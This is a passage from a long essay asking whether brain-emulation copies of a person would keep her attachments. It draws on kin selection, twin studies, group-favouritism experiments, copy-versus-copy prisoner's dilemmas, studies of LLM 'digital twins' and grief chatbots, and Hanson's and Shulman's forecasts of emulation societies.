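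Clones have a relatedness of 1, so natural selection favours helping a clone whenever the clone gains more than the helper loses. *The Meaning of Death* makes this point about infections that grow from a single parasite. Some clones make extreme sacrifices. *Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (Dunn, Dunn and colleagues, 2014) describes a wasp whose eggs each multiply into many larvae inside a caterpillar. A few of the larvae become soldiers, which attack competitors and never reproduce.

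Human identical twins also have a relatedness of 1, yet very few give up having children in order to raise a twin's. One likely reason is that identical twins are rare, at about four births in a thousand, so selection has had little chance to shape how they treat each other. The rule also explains only how a disposition evolved, which doesn't settle what any individual wants. C might have no genes, and she would still treat D according to whatever kin feelings Mara already had.

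People also help relatives because other relatives expect them to. Jones calculates the effect for two sisters who could each help a third. A sister acting alone counts half of the third sister's gain, so helping is worthwhile only if the third sister gains more than twice what the helper loses. If the two agree to help together or not at all, each counts her own loss plus half of the other's, and half of the third sister's gain from both of them. The third sister then has to gain only one and a half times what each helper loses, as if relatedness had risen from 0.5 to 0.67. Copies could put similar pressure on each other. If D fell ill, C might sit with her even if C felt very little for D, because Mara would think badly of C otherwise.

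### What makes a sister feel like a sister

People can't see genes, so they need another way to tell who their relatives are. In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) propose that the mind relies on two cues that would have been dependable among our ancestors: seeing your own mother care for a newborn, and the number of years you live with another child while growing up.

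They tested this by asking more than 600 people how much they helped a particular sibling and how disgusting they would find sex with that sibling. Younger siblings can't have seen an older one as a newborn. The longer they had lived with the older sibling, the more they helped and the more disgust they reported. Older siblings who had seen their mother with the baby helped a lot, however long they had lived with the child. In the 128 pairs where the researchers could compare the two cues, having seen the baby still predicted help after they controlled for years together (a correlation of 0.22), but years together barely predicted help after they controlled for having seen the baby (0.04).

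People's beliefs about whether they were related mattered less. Those who had lived with a sibling longer helped that sibling more, even if they thought the sibling was adopted or a stepsibling. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* likewise found that living together had more influence than genes. These are correlations, so something else about the families could be responsible, but Lieberman and colleagues looked for other cues and found none that worked better.

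C's feelings for her brother should survive, since both cues shaped them in Mara long ago. But C has no memory of D as a baby or of growing up with her. Our ancestors never met copies of themselves, so evolution could not have produced a cue for recognizing one. C knows that D is closer to her than any sister, but the evidence suggests that this knowledge may create a weaker bond than a shared childhood would. Moving in together now might not help much, because the cue that Lieberman and colleagues studied was time together before adulthood.

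### Twins who grew up together and twins who didn't

Kin cues aren't the only source of affection, and identical twins have a good deal of affection for each other. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, had 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged 10 to 82, play a prisoner's dilemma. In this game each player does better by letting the other down, but both do better if they cooperate than if neither does. The identical twins cooperated more often and for longer than the fraternal twins.

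Identical twins are also good at matching each other without talking. *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins* compared 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of unrelated children of the same age raised as siblings. The children, aged 7 to 13, tried to give the same answers as their partners, and the identical twins agreed most.

But twins who grow up together have had years to become friends. The psychologist Nancy Segal also worked on the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart, whose 137 pairs grew up in different homes and mostly met as adults. In *Meeting one's twin* (2003), Segal, Hershberger and Arad report on 44 identical and 33 fraternal pairs. The twins parted at eight months old on average and met again about 37 years later. They rated how close they felt to each other on a six-point scale, from closer than best friends to less close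 than they felt to most people they met for the first time.

According to Segal's later summary in *Twins Reared Together and Apart* (2017), about 80% of the identical twins and 60% of the fraternal twins felt closer to their twin than to a best friend, or more familiar with their twin than with a best friend. Only 20 to 30% felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. How much time the twins had spent together made almost no difference.

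This is encouraging for C and D, who would also meet as adults. It fits less well with the idea that feeling depends on a shared childhood, although Lieberman and colleagues measured help and Segal and colleagues measured closeness. The reunited twins had also volunteered for about fifty hours of tests together, and pairs who disliked each other would presumably have avoided that. A twin newly found after 37 years is also more exciting than a brother who has always been around. Earlier studies of separated identical twins are slightly less encouraging. Of the 54 pairs whose relationship was clear from the records, 40 became close and 14 didn't.

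The results from twins who grow up together are also mixed. In *Using Twins to Better Understand Sibling Relationships*, parents reported that identical twins treated each other no better than fraternal twins or ordinary siblings did. The questionnaire mostly covered behaviour rather than closeness, so twins may feel closer than they act. *Social Support and Strain Across Close Relationships* describes twin relationships as more intense than those of other siblings, in both conflict and support.

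Jack and Oskar, a pair of identical twins in the Minnesota study, developed opposing national loyalties. They were born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Jewish father and a Catholic mother. Jack stayed with his father and grew up Jewish under British rule, while Oskar grew up Catholic in Nazi Germany and joined the Hitler Youth. Each boy worried that people would find out about the other half of his background. Oskar responded by becoming very pro-German, and Jack by becoming very pro-British. They met at 20, disliked each other's politics and parted without expecting to meet again, but they reunited for the study in middle age. Segal reports that each realised he would have held the opinions he now loathed if they had swapped places.

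Jack and Oskar were separated as babies, while C and D would be adults with settled views, so the copies should drift apart more slowly. But the twins formed loyalties in the same way and still ended up on opposite sides. If C emigrated and D stayed at home, they too could develop opposing loyalties after enough years.

### People with the same face

Critics of twin research say identical twins may have similar personalities because they look alike and people therefore treat them alike. Segal (2013) tested this in *Personality similarity in unrelated look-alike pairs*, using strangers whom the photographer François Brunelle had paired for his portraits because they looked like twins. If looks shaped personality in this way, these pairs should have had similar personalities, but they didn't. Their average correlation across five major traits was about −0.05, and it was −0.03 when Segal repeated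 the study. For identical twins raised apart, it is about 0.53.

Looking alike did not make the look-alikes close either. When Segal's research had grown to 45 look-alike pairs, far fewer of them described a close relationship than reunited twins did, whether identical or fraternal.

So physical likeness alone doesn't seem to produce closeness. Segal thinks closeness comes from perceiving a similar character. She told KCRW that people feel drawn to someone in whom they see bits of themselves. *Playing with Strangers* (Launay and Dunbar, 2015) found something similar among unrelated people. It introduced participants to virtual partners and varied how many traits the two shared. Each further shared trait made the partner more likeable, and religion, ethical views and taste in music were among the most important. C and D would share all of these traits on Tuesday.

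The comparison can't separate the effect of character from that of belief, though, because reunited twins know they are twins and look-alikes know they are strangers. Fraternal twins, who are much less alike than identical twins, still felt close far more often than adoptive siblings did, which suggests that knowing they are twins accounts for some of the closeness. On either explanation, C and D should feel close at first, because they are alike in character and know where they came from. The predictions would differ if D changed a great deal. C should then lose interest in D if closeness depends on perceived likeness, but not necessarily if it depends on knowing that they were once one woman.

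### Labels that were enough

The copies might also stick together simply because they belong to the same group, regardless of kinship or character. In 1971, Tajfel, Billig and colleagues tested how little it takes to make people favour their own group. They divided schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as whether a boy preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky. Each boy then shared out small sums of money between two others, knowing only their code numbers and their groups. The boys favoured their own group even though they couldn't give any money to themselves.

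In some of the choices, a boy could give 19 points to a member of his own group and 25 to a member of the other, or 7 and 1, or something in between. The first option gives his own group the most and also gives the most overall. But Tajfel and colleagues found that the difference between the groups influenced the boys most clearly, and that they would accept less for their own side to keep it ahead.

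Henri Tajfel and John Turner later built social identity theory on such results. According to the theory, people take part of their self-respect from the groups they belong to, so they want those groups to compare well with others. Alternatively, people may favour their own group out of self-interest, because they expect its other members to do the same for them. In 1993, David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues told participants that their own payment was fixed whatever anyone else chose, and the favouritism disappeared.

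Either explanation supports the prediction that copies would form a new group. "Copy" is a much more significant label than "likes Klee", and shopkeepers and union officials would keep reminding C and D of it. C and D could also expect each other to return favours. Robin Hanson forecasts that such groups of copies would become clans.

The theory equally supports the rival prediction that copies would keep their old groups and compete inside them. C wakes up already proud of being a nurse and a speaker of her language. If self-respect comes from those groups, she and D will both want standing in them. The boys in the experiments had no other group at stake when they divided the money, so we can't infer from their choices which loyalty would be stronger. Presumably that would depend partly on whether the old groups accepted the copies.

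Copies of Mara might be loyal to all other copies, but trivial labels could also divide them. The experiments suggest that if the clinic ran a thousand Maras in two batches, the first batch might soon favour its own members over the second.

### Wanting the same thing and wanting to be different

Marilynn Brewer argued in 1991 that people want both to belong and to stand out, and are most loyal to groups that let them do both. A group made up only of Maras offers a great deal of belonging but hardly any way to stand out. Experiments by Howard Fromkin in the 1970s suggest that such sameness could be unpleasant. People told they were almost the same as thousands of other students felt worse than people told they were more distinctive.

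Outsiders may find a crowd of Maras unpleasant too. *The clone devaluation effect* (Yonemitsu, Sasaki and colleagues, 2021) reports six studies in which people thought pictures of several people with the same face were eerier than pictures of people with different faces. If C and D had robot bodies, a clinic could avoid this by giving them different faces.

Similar people also make natural rivals. In 1980 Abraham Tesser and Jonathan Smith had people give clues in a word game to a friend and to strangers. People gave the friend easier clues than they gave the strangers when they thought it was just a game, but harder ones when they thought it measured an important ability. Losing to a friend hurts more than losing to a stranger when we care about the ability being tested. C cares about nursing as much as D does, and if D gets the only job on the ward, C can't explain it by saying that D was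 born cleverer.

Twins don't fit this pattern neatly. In a 1934 experiment that Segal and colleagues describe, identical twin children worked side by side, and the more skilful twin let the other catch up. Fraternal twins competed intensely when they thought their abilities were equal. In 1998, Loh and Elliott found that identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins when they couldn't be sure of equal rewards. When equal rewards were certain, identical twins cooperated less. Perhaps identical twins feel free to compete when neither can lose out. If so, they might cooperate more over an indivisible prize like Mara's job.

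Even clones, with a relatedness of 1, compete for things they can't share. Horned aphids butt heads over feeding sites on bamboo leaves, and Uematsu, Yang and Foster (2025), in *The kin-selected context of dueling in horned aphids*, found that 42 of the 75 duels they genotyped were between members of the same clone. The duels lasted about three minutes and caused no injuries. When the two differed in age, the older aphid won 83% of the time. Uematsu and colleagues suggest that the duels are a quick, harmless way to decide which aphid can make better use of the site, rather than real fights. C and D could settle who gets the job just as easily by tossing a coin, provided that the loser cared about the winner's success. A loser who cared only about her own success would have a reason to demand another toss.

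### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

Suppose C and D are in separate rooms with 150 yen each. Each can keep the money or give it all to the other, and the experimenter doubles any money given. They choose at the same time and can't talk. *Unravelling the relation between altruistic cooperativeness trait, smiles, and cooperation* used these payoffs with human players, who could also give part of the money.

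| | D gives | D keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **C gives** | C gets 300, D gets 300 | C gets 0, D gets 450 |
| **C keeps** | C gets 450, D gets 0 | C gets 150, D gets 150 |

Whatever D does, C ends up with 150 yen more by keeping her money, and the same is true of D. But if both keep their money, they end up with half of what they would have if both had given it away.

Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that players who reason equally well should give. If there is a right answer, both will find it and do the same thing, so the only possible results are 300 each or 150 each, and giving leads to the better one. Hofstadter called this "superrationality" and tried a similar game on 20 friends, in which each friend's single choice counted against all the others. Fourteen defected, the equivalent of keeping the money. They won $43 each and the six cooperators won $15 each, while universal cooperation would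 have earned everyone $57. Hofstadter had chosen clever people, but most of them either didn't expect the others to think as they did or didn't see why it mattered.

Exact copies would have much better grounds for expecting to make the same choice. David Lewis had already considered players who are replicas of each other in 1979, and had reached the opposite conclusion. He showed that their game is a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave a separate thousand dollars on the table. C's 150 yen, which she can keep for certain, is like the thousand dollars. The 300 yen she will receive if D gives is like the million, because D's choice is as good as a prediction of her own. Lewis thought you should take the thousand dollars, because doing so can't change what is in the box. By the same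 reasoning, C should keep her 150 yen, because nothing she does changes what D does in the other room.

An obvious objection to Lewis's advice is that copies who follow it end up poorer than copies who follow Hofstadter's. Lewis answered such objections by saying that the setup rewards irrational people, and that a rational person can regret this but can't change it. The disagreement is over whether C should judge an act by what it causes or by what it is evidence of. C's giving is excellent evidence that D is giving too, but it doesn't make D give. Some decision theorists reply that if C and D run the same program on the same inputs, C is in effect deciding what that program does in both rooms. That reply is weaker once the copies have lived apart, because they are then different programs with a common origin.

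Hofstadter's argument can work even if the copies don't always choose alike. If they do so with probability *p*, a copy who gives can expect 300*p* yen, and a copy who keeps can expect 150*p* + 450(1 − *p*). Giving has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 0.75. The psychologist Ilan Fischer has proposed that ordinary people behave roughly like this, cooperating when they think an opponent is similar enough to choose as they do. The threshold for "similar enough" depends on the game's payoffs. In experiments he published in 2009, people cooperated more in one-off games when they saw the other player as more like themselves, and the threshold helped predict when they would cooperate.

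If Fischer is right, C and D would probably cooperate on Tuesday, whatever Lewis would have told them. But in the theory, their choices depend on how alike they *believe* they are, and a quarrel could lower that belief long before it changed how either of them actually chose. C also knows unusually well what tempts D. If she catches herself planning to keep the money, she has strong reason to think that D is planning it too.

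None of this matters if C wants D to have the money as much as she wants it for herself. She would give, because giving costs her 150 yen and brings D 300. Segal and Hershberger's identical twins may have cooperated because they cared about each other in this way or because they expected their choices to match, and we can't tell which from the game.

### A past that twins never shared

Identical twins are much less alike than C and D would be. In the Minnesota study, the typical correlation between identical twins' personality scores was 0.49 for twins raised apart and 0.51 for twins raised together. On Tuesday morning, C and D would get almost exactly the same scores. They should be better than twins at predicting each other, and the twin studies probably understate how easily C and D could coordinate.

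Twins share genes, and usually a home, but they have separate memories from the start, and separate names and friends for as long as they can remember. C and D both remember the same wedding as their own, and have equally vivid memories of owning the same flat. So they would have far more to quarrel about than twins do, and no childhood practice at dividing things up or quarrelling with each other.

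C and D would also know each other's secrets. Unlike a reunited twin, who meets a stranger and is delighted to discover how alike they are, C remembers doing every mean thing that D did before Monday. How she feels about D may therefore depend on what Mara thought of herself. No twin study measures this, because a twin can dislike herself and still be very fond of her sister.

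## Software imitations of particular people

Unlike an identical twin, who has her own memories, a digital twin has only the information somebody has supplied about one person's life. Comparing its answers with that person's shows how much of an attachment people reveal when they describe themselves.

### From an interview to an imitation

Most digital twins consist of a general-purpose language model and a file about one person. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes twins built from two-hour interviews with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer asked 99 scripted questions aloud, beginning with the person's life story, and added about 80 follow-up questions. It asked people whether a union covered their job, what they valued most and what they hoped for in a few years' time. They spoke about 6,500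 words on average.

To get an answer from a digital twin, the researchers put the transcript into the model's instructions, tell it to imitate the person interviewed and add a new question. Other designs use old survey answers, or a dead person's chat logs and voice recordings. Some researchers also fine-tune the model, adjusting its internal settings using examples of how people answered. Joon Sung Park, who led the interview project, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that the model is "trying to role-play as the person it just interviewed". Park compared it to a good friend or a therapist guessing someone's answers.

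Park and colleagues estimate that the interview transcripts contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, the model can infer that they probably have no supervisor at work.

An emulation wouldn't need such clues. A digital twin of Mara, like the diary model, would have to combine her remarks about her brother with patterns learned from text about other people's brothers.

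### Matching survey answers

In 2024, digital twins matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents*. The questions came from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about politics, religion, family and trust in institutions since the 1970s. Park and colleagues have since rebuilt the twins with a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, and got better results.

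| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, every time | 59.3% |
| Model with a few demographic facts | 60.4% |
| Model with the interview | 69.4% |
| Model with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| A smaller model with the same material, fine-tuned on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The same person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

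Together, the interview and survey answers took the model about two-thirds of the way from the score for always giving the most common answer to the person's own consistency. Fine-tuning took the smaller model nearly four-fifths of the way. This is a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5, which gives 92%, because always giving the most common answer would score 75% by that calculation.

Much of the benefit remained when the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, with accuracy falling only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with bullet points lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the facts people mentioned seem to have mattered more than how they worded them.

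Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) published *Twin-2K-500*, a dataset that anyone can use to build and test digital twins. They asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over several weeks, then used digital twins to predict their answers to a set of classic psychology experiments and a shopping task. The twins were 71.7% accurate, compared with 81.7% for the people's own retest and 59.2% for random guessing.

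Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) later ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, inviting the same people back for 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, the digital twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, where 1 is perfect. A model given only 14 demographic facts about each person scored 0.746, and one given no information about anyone scored 0.734. The twins were a little better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but their average correlation with the real people's results was only 0.20.

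These results probably differ from Park and colleagues' largely because the questions were different. Someone's other opinions are a good guide to what they think about religion or the courts, but a poorer guide to how they will respond to a new experiment. Peng and colleagues also trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 people's actual answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. So even 500 answers about a person don't contain enough information to predict much of what that person will do in a new situation. As late as September 2026, *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* still treated it as an open question whether the personal information in digital twins is strong and stable enough to replace asking people.

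### Giving money away

People have no money at stake when they answer a survey, so Park and colleagues also had their participants play five games for real money. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. In the trust game, one player sends money, which the experimenters increase, and the other decides how much to return. The table shows how well digital twins based on both interviews and survey answers predicted which people would be more generous. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction, and 0 would be no better than chance.

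| Choice | Digital twin and person | Person and same person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Amount given in the dictator game | 0.13 | 0.45 |
| Amount sent in the trust game | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| Share returned in the trust game | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Contribution to a common pot | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The first version of the digital twins had looked much better at predicting choices in the games, with a score that *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives as 66% of people's own consistency. But that measure compared each person's choices across all five games, so a twin could score well largely by knowing which games draw larger sums from everybody. The newer digital twins' errors were no smaller than those of a rule that predicts the average choice for everyone.

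People aren't very consistent in these games. In a group of 200, they made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time, whereas their digital twins made the same choice 87% of the time when run twice. This inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction could be, but it doesn't explain most of the failure. Correcting for it raised the average correlation for digital twins with interviews alone only from 0.11 to 0.19.

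The digital twins also came closer than people did to choosing whatever would earn the most money. Fine-tuning instead produced a model that contributed too much and gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on those values when money or reputation is at stake. Even if Mara talked for ten minutes about solidarity, a program given the transcript might not predict whether she would be the first or the last on her ward to pay into a strike fund.

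Participants in Toubia and colleagues' study played similar games. On average, they gave away 39% in the dictator game and offered 46% in the ultimatum game. These choices were included in the information given to the digital twins, so they are not a test of whether a program could have predicted them.

### Politics, fairness and blame

The digital twins of 2025 made some obvious political errors. About 45% of Toubia and colleagues' participants supported more deportations, but 74% of their digital twins opposed them. About 45% of the people refused a hypothetical vaccine that had some risk of killing them, but only 4% of the digital twins did. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers correlated less with people's answers on political questions, and on questions where people might want to make a good impression, than on others. The digital twins' answers also showed more trust in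 other people's fairness than the people's own answers did.

Park and colleagues' newer digital twins have almost no overall lean to the left or the right, but their opinions still follow ideology more closely than real people's do. The average correlation between an attitude and the person's ideology was 0.26 among the participants, 0.38 for digital twins given interviews and survey answers, and 0.57 for those given only demographic facts. If Mara were a religious conservative who was also eager to strike, a program would be more likely to get her wrong than to get wrong a colleague who agreed with one party about everything. The researchers also conducted every interview in English, which is poorly suited to learning what a minority language means to someone.

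The evidence on moral judgment comes from experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with both people and digital twins. One tested whether people see a harm as worse when they think it was intended. The effect was 0.41 standard deviations in people and 0.81 in the digital twins. In another, on how people feel about unfair treatment, the effect was 0.37 in people and 2.71 in the digital twins. Across five experiments, effects that were larger in people tended to be larger in the digital twins too, but the twins exaggerated most of them, partly because their answers varied too little. A digital twin can therefore reproduce people's general dislike of unfairness but miss that it hardly bothers some of them.

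Hope has been tested less. Park and colleagues asked every participant about it at the end of the interview, but they used the replies to build the digital twins. They then tested how well the twins predicted survey answers, personality traits, game choices and reactions to experiments.

### The average nurse and Mara

Peng and colleagues describe two people with similar backgrounds who rate a feeling at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Digital twins given only demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins given full information might answer 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the twins with full information rank the two people in the right order.

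The first pair of digital twins would exactly match the average amount these two people would give up for their union, which might satisfy a union official planning a strike. But the program would have missed the difference between a nurse who hardly cares and one who cares a fair amount, and that difference is what matters for judging whether Mara's own commitment has carried over.

This kind of error was common in Peng and colleagues' studies. The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answers also missed the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which makes a whole panel of digital twins about as informative as asking ten real people.

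The likely cause is that the language model starts from a general pattern of how people answer and adjusts only partly to the individual. Digital twins' answers were closer to those the same model gave without personal information than to the real person's. They were closer still to the answers of a model given only demographic facts, which is why Peng and colleagues call the problem stereotyping.

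Richer interviews and a newer model have considerably reduced the tendency of software imitations to answer like a generic model instead of the person. Park and colleagues' digital twins built from interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with a generic version of the model 64% of the time. Twins built only from demographic facts agreed with the person 61% of the time and with the generic version 75% of the time. The spread of answers also rose from 70% to 87% of the human spread.

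People with strong commitments may still be the hardest to imitate. In Peng and colleagues' studies, imitations were most accurate for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Park and colleagues found that interviews and survey answers narrowed the gaps in accuracy between people of different politics, education and income, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

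### Testing the tests

These scores don't predict how closely C would resemble Mara. A program may get Mara's religion right because she mentioned what she does on Sunday mornings, which doesn't show that a brain scan would preserve her faith. A program's failure to predict her generosity also isn't evidence that the scan would lose it, because C's generosity wouldn't depend on Mara having described it to an interviewer.

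Digital twins could help a clinic choose its tests for an emulation, though. If a program working from a two-hour interview with Mara can pass a test, passing it doesn't show that the scan captured anything she wouldn't have told a stranger. Opinion surveys are therefore weak tests, since the best imitation comes within about four percentage points of people's own consistency. Games for real money are better because imitations mostly fail at them, but Mara would have to play many rounds before the scan.

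Digital twins would be less useful for repeat tests in later years, because a twin built from a single interview doesn't change as the person does. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) describes twins of 6,276 members of a repeatedly surveyed Dutch panel, built from their earlier answers to predict their later ones. Data from such panels could show how quickly a twin goes out of date.

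### How people treat the imitations

Companies already sell digital twins. Park and two of the project's other researchers co-founded one, Simile, which has raised $100 million, according to Peng and colleagues. So far, the original person keeps authority over the imitation. For 25 years after the study, people who took part in Park and colleagues' project can ask the researchers to remove their data. Islam and Tookey (2026), in *Distributed Human Identity*, propose imitations that could chair a meeting in someone's place, but the original person could approve or overrule whatever the imitation did. Nobody in these arrangements treats the imitation as a second person with claims of its own.

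When the original is dead, relatives have more say over what the imitation becomes. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked with a chatbot version of a dead person for at least a month. Half had recreated a grandparent and seven a parent. Li and Lan recruited them on social media platforms where people discuss digital mourning, so the participants probably liked these chatbots more than most people would.

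The users did much of the work of building the imitations. One woman left out private matters about her grandmother because she thought families shouldn't spread their shame. Another corrected the program when it didn't sound like her father, telling it, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." She also admitted that she was gradually forgetting how stern he had been, because she didn't want him to become like that. An imitation made this way may preserve the daughter's love for her father better than his actual character.

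Many users spoke to the chatbot as though it were the dead person, and some made excuses for it, like the man who put his chatbot's forgetfulness down to his uncle's age. But users also knew they were talking to a program. One woman felt guilty for having once thought that her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. Talking to the chatbot felt like being forgiven, and it helped, although she said, "I know it is not real." Forgiveness normally has to come from the person wronged, just as release from a promise has to come from the person it was made to, and she doesn't seem to have thought the program had the standing to forgive her. A man who had recreated a friend was afraid of becoming attached and then being hurt again when he remembered that it was only an AI.

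Users of the chatbot service Character.AI have similar disagreements. In *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), one user compares chatbots of the dead to the old custom of talking at graves and imagining the reply. Another is appalled that anyone would make one of a dead child.

Relatives might therefore talk to C and take comfort from her without accepting that she was Mara. Calling a chatbot "Grandma" commits a mourner to very little, because the chatbot won't ask for a share of the house. But C might well ask for one, and her family would then have to decide whether they really believed she was Mara.

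These chatbots could also make a later copy harder to judge. A woman in Li and Lan's study showed an old photograph to the chatbot of her grandmother. The program replied with a story about a windy day when the woman, as a girl, had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck. The woman couldn't remember this, and she began to wonder whether she had forgotten it or the program had made it up. If a scan had killed Mara and the clinic took a few years to start C, her brother would be one of the few people who could say whether C was still like her. If he had spent those years talking to a chatbot of Mara, he might compare C with the chatbot instead of with Mara herself.

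## Forecasts of societies made of copies

Even if C stays as devoted to Mara's brother as Mara ever was, fifty years later emulations might be doing most of the world's work, and hardly any of them might care about anybody's brother. This could happen without any copy changing her mind, because employers might have made a million copies of somebody else.

Forecasts of such societies must therefore consider populations as well as individual minds, and they involve three separate pressures on attachments. The first is the choice of whom to copy, which is made before any copy exists. A hospital that wants 10,000 emulated nurses could scan Mara, who supports her union and keeps Sundays free for her brother, or a colleague who lives alone and never turns down a shift. If the managers pick the colleague, Mara's loyalties will be rare among nurses, even though Mara herself has not changed.

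Copies change as their experiences diverge. A copy might work with the same five people for twenty years and come to care more about them than about a family that seldom calls.

A lineage is an emulation and all the copies descended from it. Competition among lineages would matter even if the hospital copied both nurses equally and neither ever changed. If the colleague's lineage earns a little more than Mara's, or spends less on relatives, it can pay for more new copies and will eventually outnumber hers.

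### Hanson's contract lawyer

Robin Hanson, the economist who wrote *The Age of Em*, first worked through these pressures in a 1994 essay for the magazine *Extropy*. He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original will keep whatever only one person can have, such as her job, her spouse or a painting, and the copy will start without them. The lawyer doesn't feel strongly about having more people like her around, so she asks only whether the copy's life would be worth living. She agrees if the copy could earn enough, and she might agree even if it had to borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.

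Each new copy adds to the supply of lawyers, so wages fall, and most lawyers stop agreeing to further copies. A few will accept lower wages than the rest. Hanson concluded that wages would fall to near the lowest that any capable upload would accept, and that copies of that upload would make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

Most of the lawyers in Hanson's story remember a marriage to which they have no claim. This is a minor detail in his economics, but it matters for attachments. The people who would mind it most are presumably also the least likely to agree to be copied, so copying would filter out strong ties to particular people from the start.

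Widespread reluctance to be copied could stop the copying while wages were still comfortable. Hanson doubted that it would, because the willing few would multiply and copies inherit values far more reliably than children do. Such selection is slow among ordinary humans. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States, had averaged nine children per family for a century yet remain a small minority. Selection among uploads could be faster because they need no childhood or schooling, and investors could speed it up further by lending to people with the most extreme and pliable values, who would be most likely to repay.

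Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Lineages that made copies just for companionship would run short of money, and lineages that rarely made copies would shrink. The lasting ones would spend their money on whatever brought the best long-term return and give up "frills". An attachment could survive if it brought in enough money to cover its cost, as friendship among colleagues might. Hanson thought the desire for children would be among the hardest values to change, but children would be a poor investment for anyone who could copy a trained adult instead.

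He made no firm prediction about loyalty between copies. Some families of copies "might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly". He expected a member of a million-copy family to try hard to differ from the others, even in her values.

### A thousand originals

Hanson had a much more detailed picture by the time of his 2016 book. He assumes that emulations are cheap and applies standard findings from physics, economics, psychology and other fields. He starts with a lightly regulated world and tries to predict what would happen there, whether or not it should. He calls many of the results weak guesses.

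The emulations, which Hanson calls "ems", think and feel much as humans do. Most descend from about a thousand people whom employers picked for their ability and eagerness to work. All the copies of one original human form a clan. Members trust their clan more than any other group, and it can advise them using the experience of millions of people almost exactly like them. The clan is also legally liable for what its members do, so it polices their behavior.

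*The Age of Em* forecasts that copies' everyday loyalty would go mainly to their teams. Employers would usually copy whole teams together, so each new copy would start work among people it already knew. This would solve part of C's problem, because the firm would copy Mara's work friends along with her, but it couldn't copy a brother who had never agreed to a scan.

At any moment, most emulations are short-lived copies called "spurs", which do one task for a few hours and then end. In Extropy, Hanson had compared ending this way to getting too drunk to remember a party. In the book, an emulation deciding whether to end a spur asks whether it wants to remember the afternoon, and doesn't think of the choice as one about death. The reviewer in Reason (*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*) finds this hard to believe, since every spur would be a fully aware mind with its own identity.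 Spurs with only an afternoon's computing time would have little chance to organize a revolt, but the reviewer still expects serious conflict.

Hanson's comparison of ending a spur, a short-lived copy, to forgetting a party is most convincing from the point of view of whoever survives. The drinker who forgets the party wakes up the next morning, but the spur doesn't. However, competition would favour people who didn't feel that difference, so Hanson may be right about how members of such a society would see a spur's end, even if he is wrong about how most of us would.

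Hanson also thinks that poverty and danger pushed farming societies towards religion, conformity and self-sacrifice, and that people have drifted away from these as they got richer. He expects emulations to drift back because they would earn barely enough to exist.

| Attachment | Hanson's forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Team and clan | Stronger | Teams start life together, and clans answer for their members |
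| Religion | Probably stronger | Poorer societies tend to be more religious, and doctrines can adapt |
| Country and marriage | Stronger | Farming societies valued both |
| Romantic love | Persists | Emulations keep human feelings |
| Raising children | Weaker | Copying an adult is cheaper |
| Equality and democracy | Weaker | Poorer societies accept rank more readily, and minds that run at different speeds are hard to count equally |
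| Fear of one's own death | Weaker | Other copies carry on |

Several of these attachments would persist in odd forms. Christians, Reason notes, would have to decide whether copies share their sins, and whether it is a sin to make a spur who foreseeably does wrong. Older copies of a couple might arrange a marriage between younger ones because they know how their own marriage turned out. If an emulation became lovesick, its managers might replace it with a version saved before the trouble began. If they did this to a heartbroken C, she wouldn't recover, because a C who had never met the man would take her place.

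The forecasts about religion and rank depend on the theory about wealth, which the economist Bryan Caplan disputes in a 2016 review on Econlib. Caplan says income has almost no correlation with conservatism as people normally use the word, because the rich tend to be more liberal on social issues and more conservative on economic ones. If so, Hanson could still be right that poor emulations would be pious and married, but we should expect them to want more redistribution, not less. The theory also concerns people who grew up poor, whereas copies of billionaires and Olympic medallists would remember different childhoods.

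### Shulman's superorganisms

Hanson's emulations are loyal to their clans but still look after themselves. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

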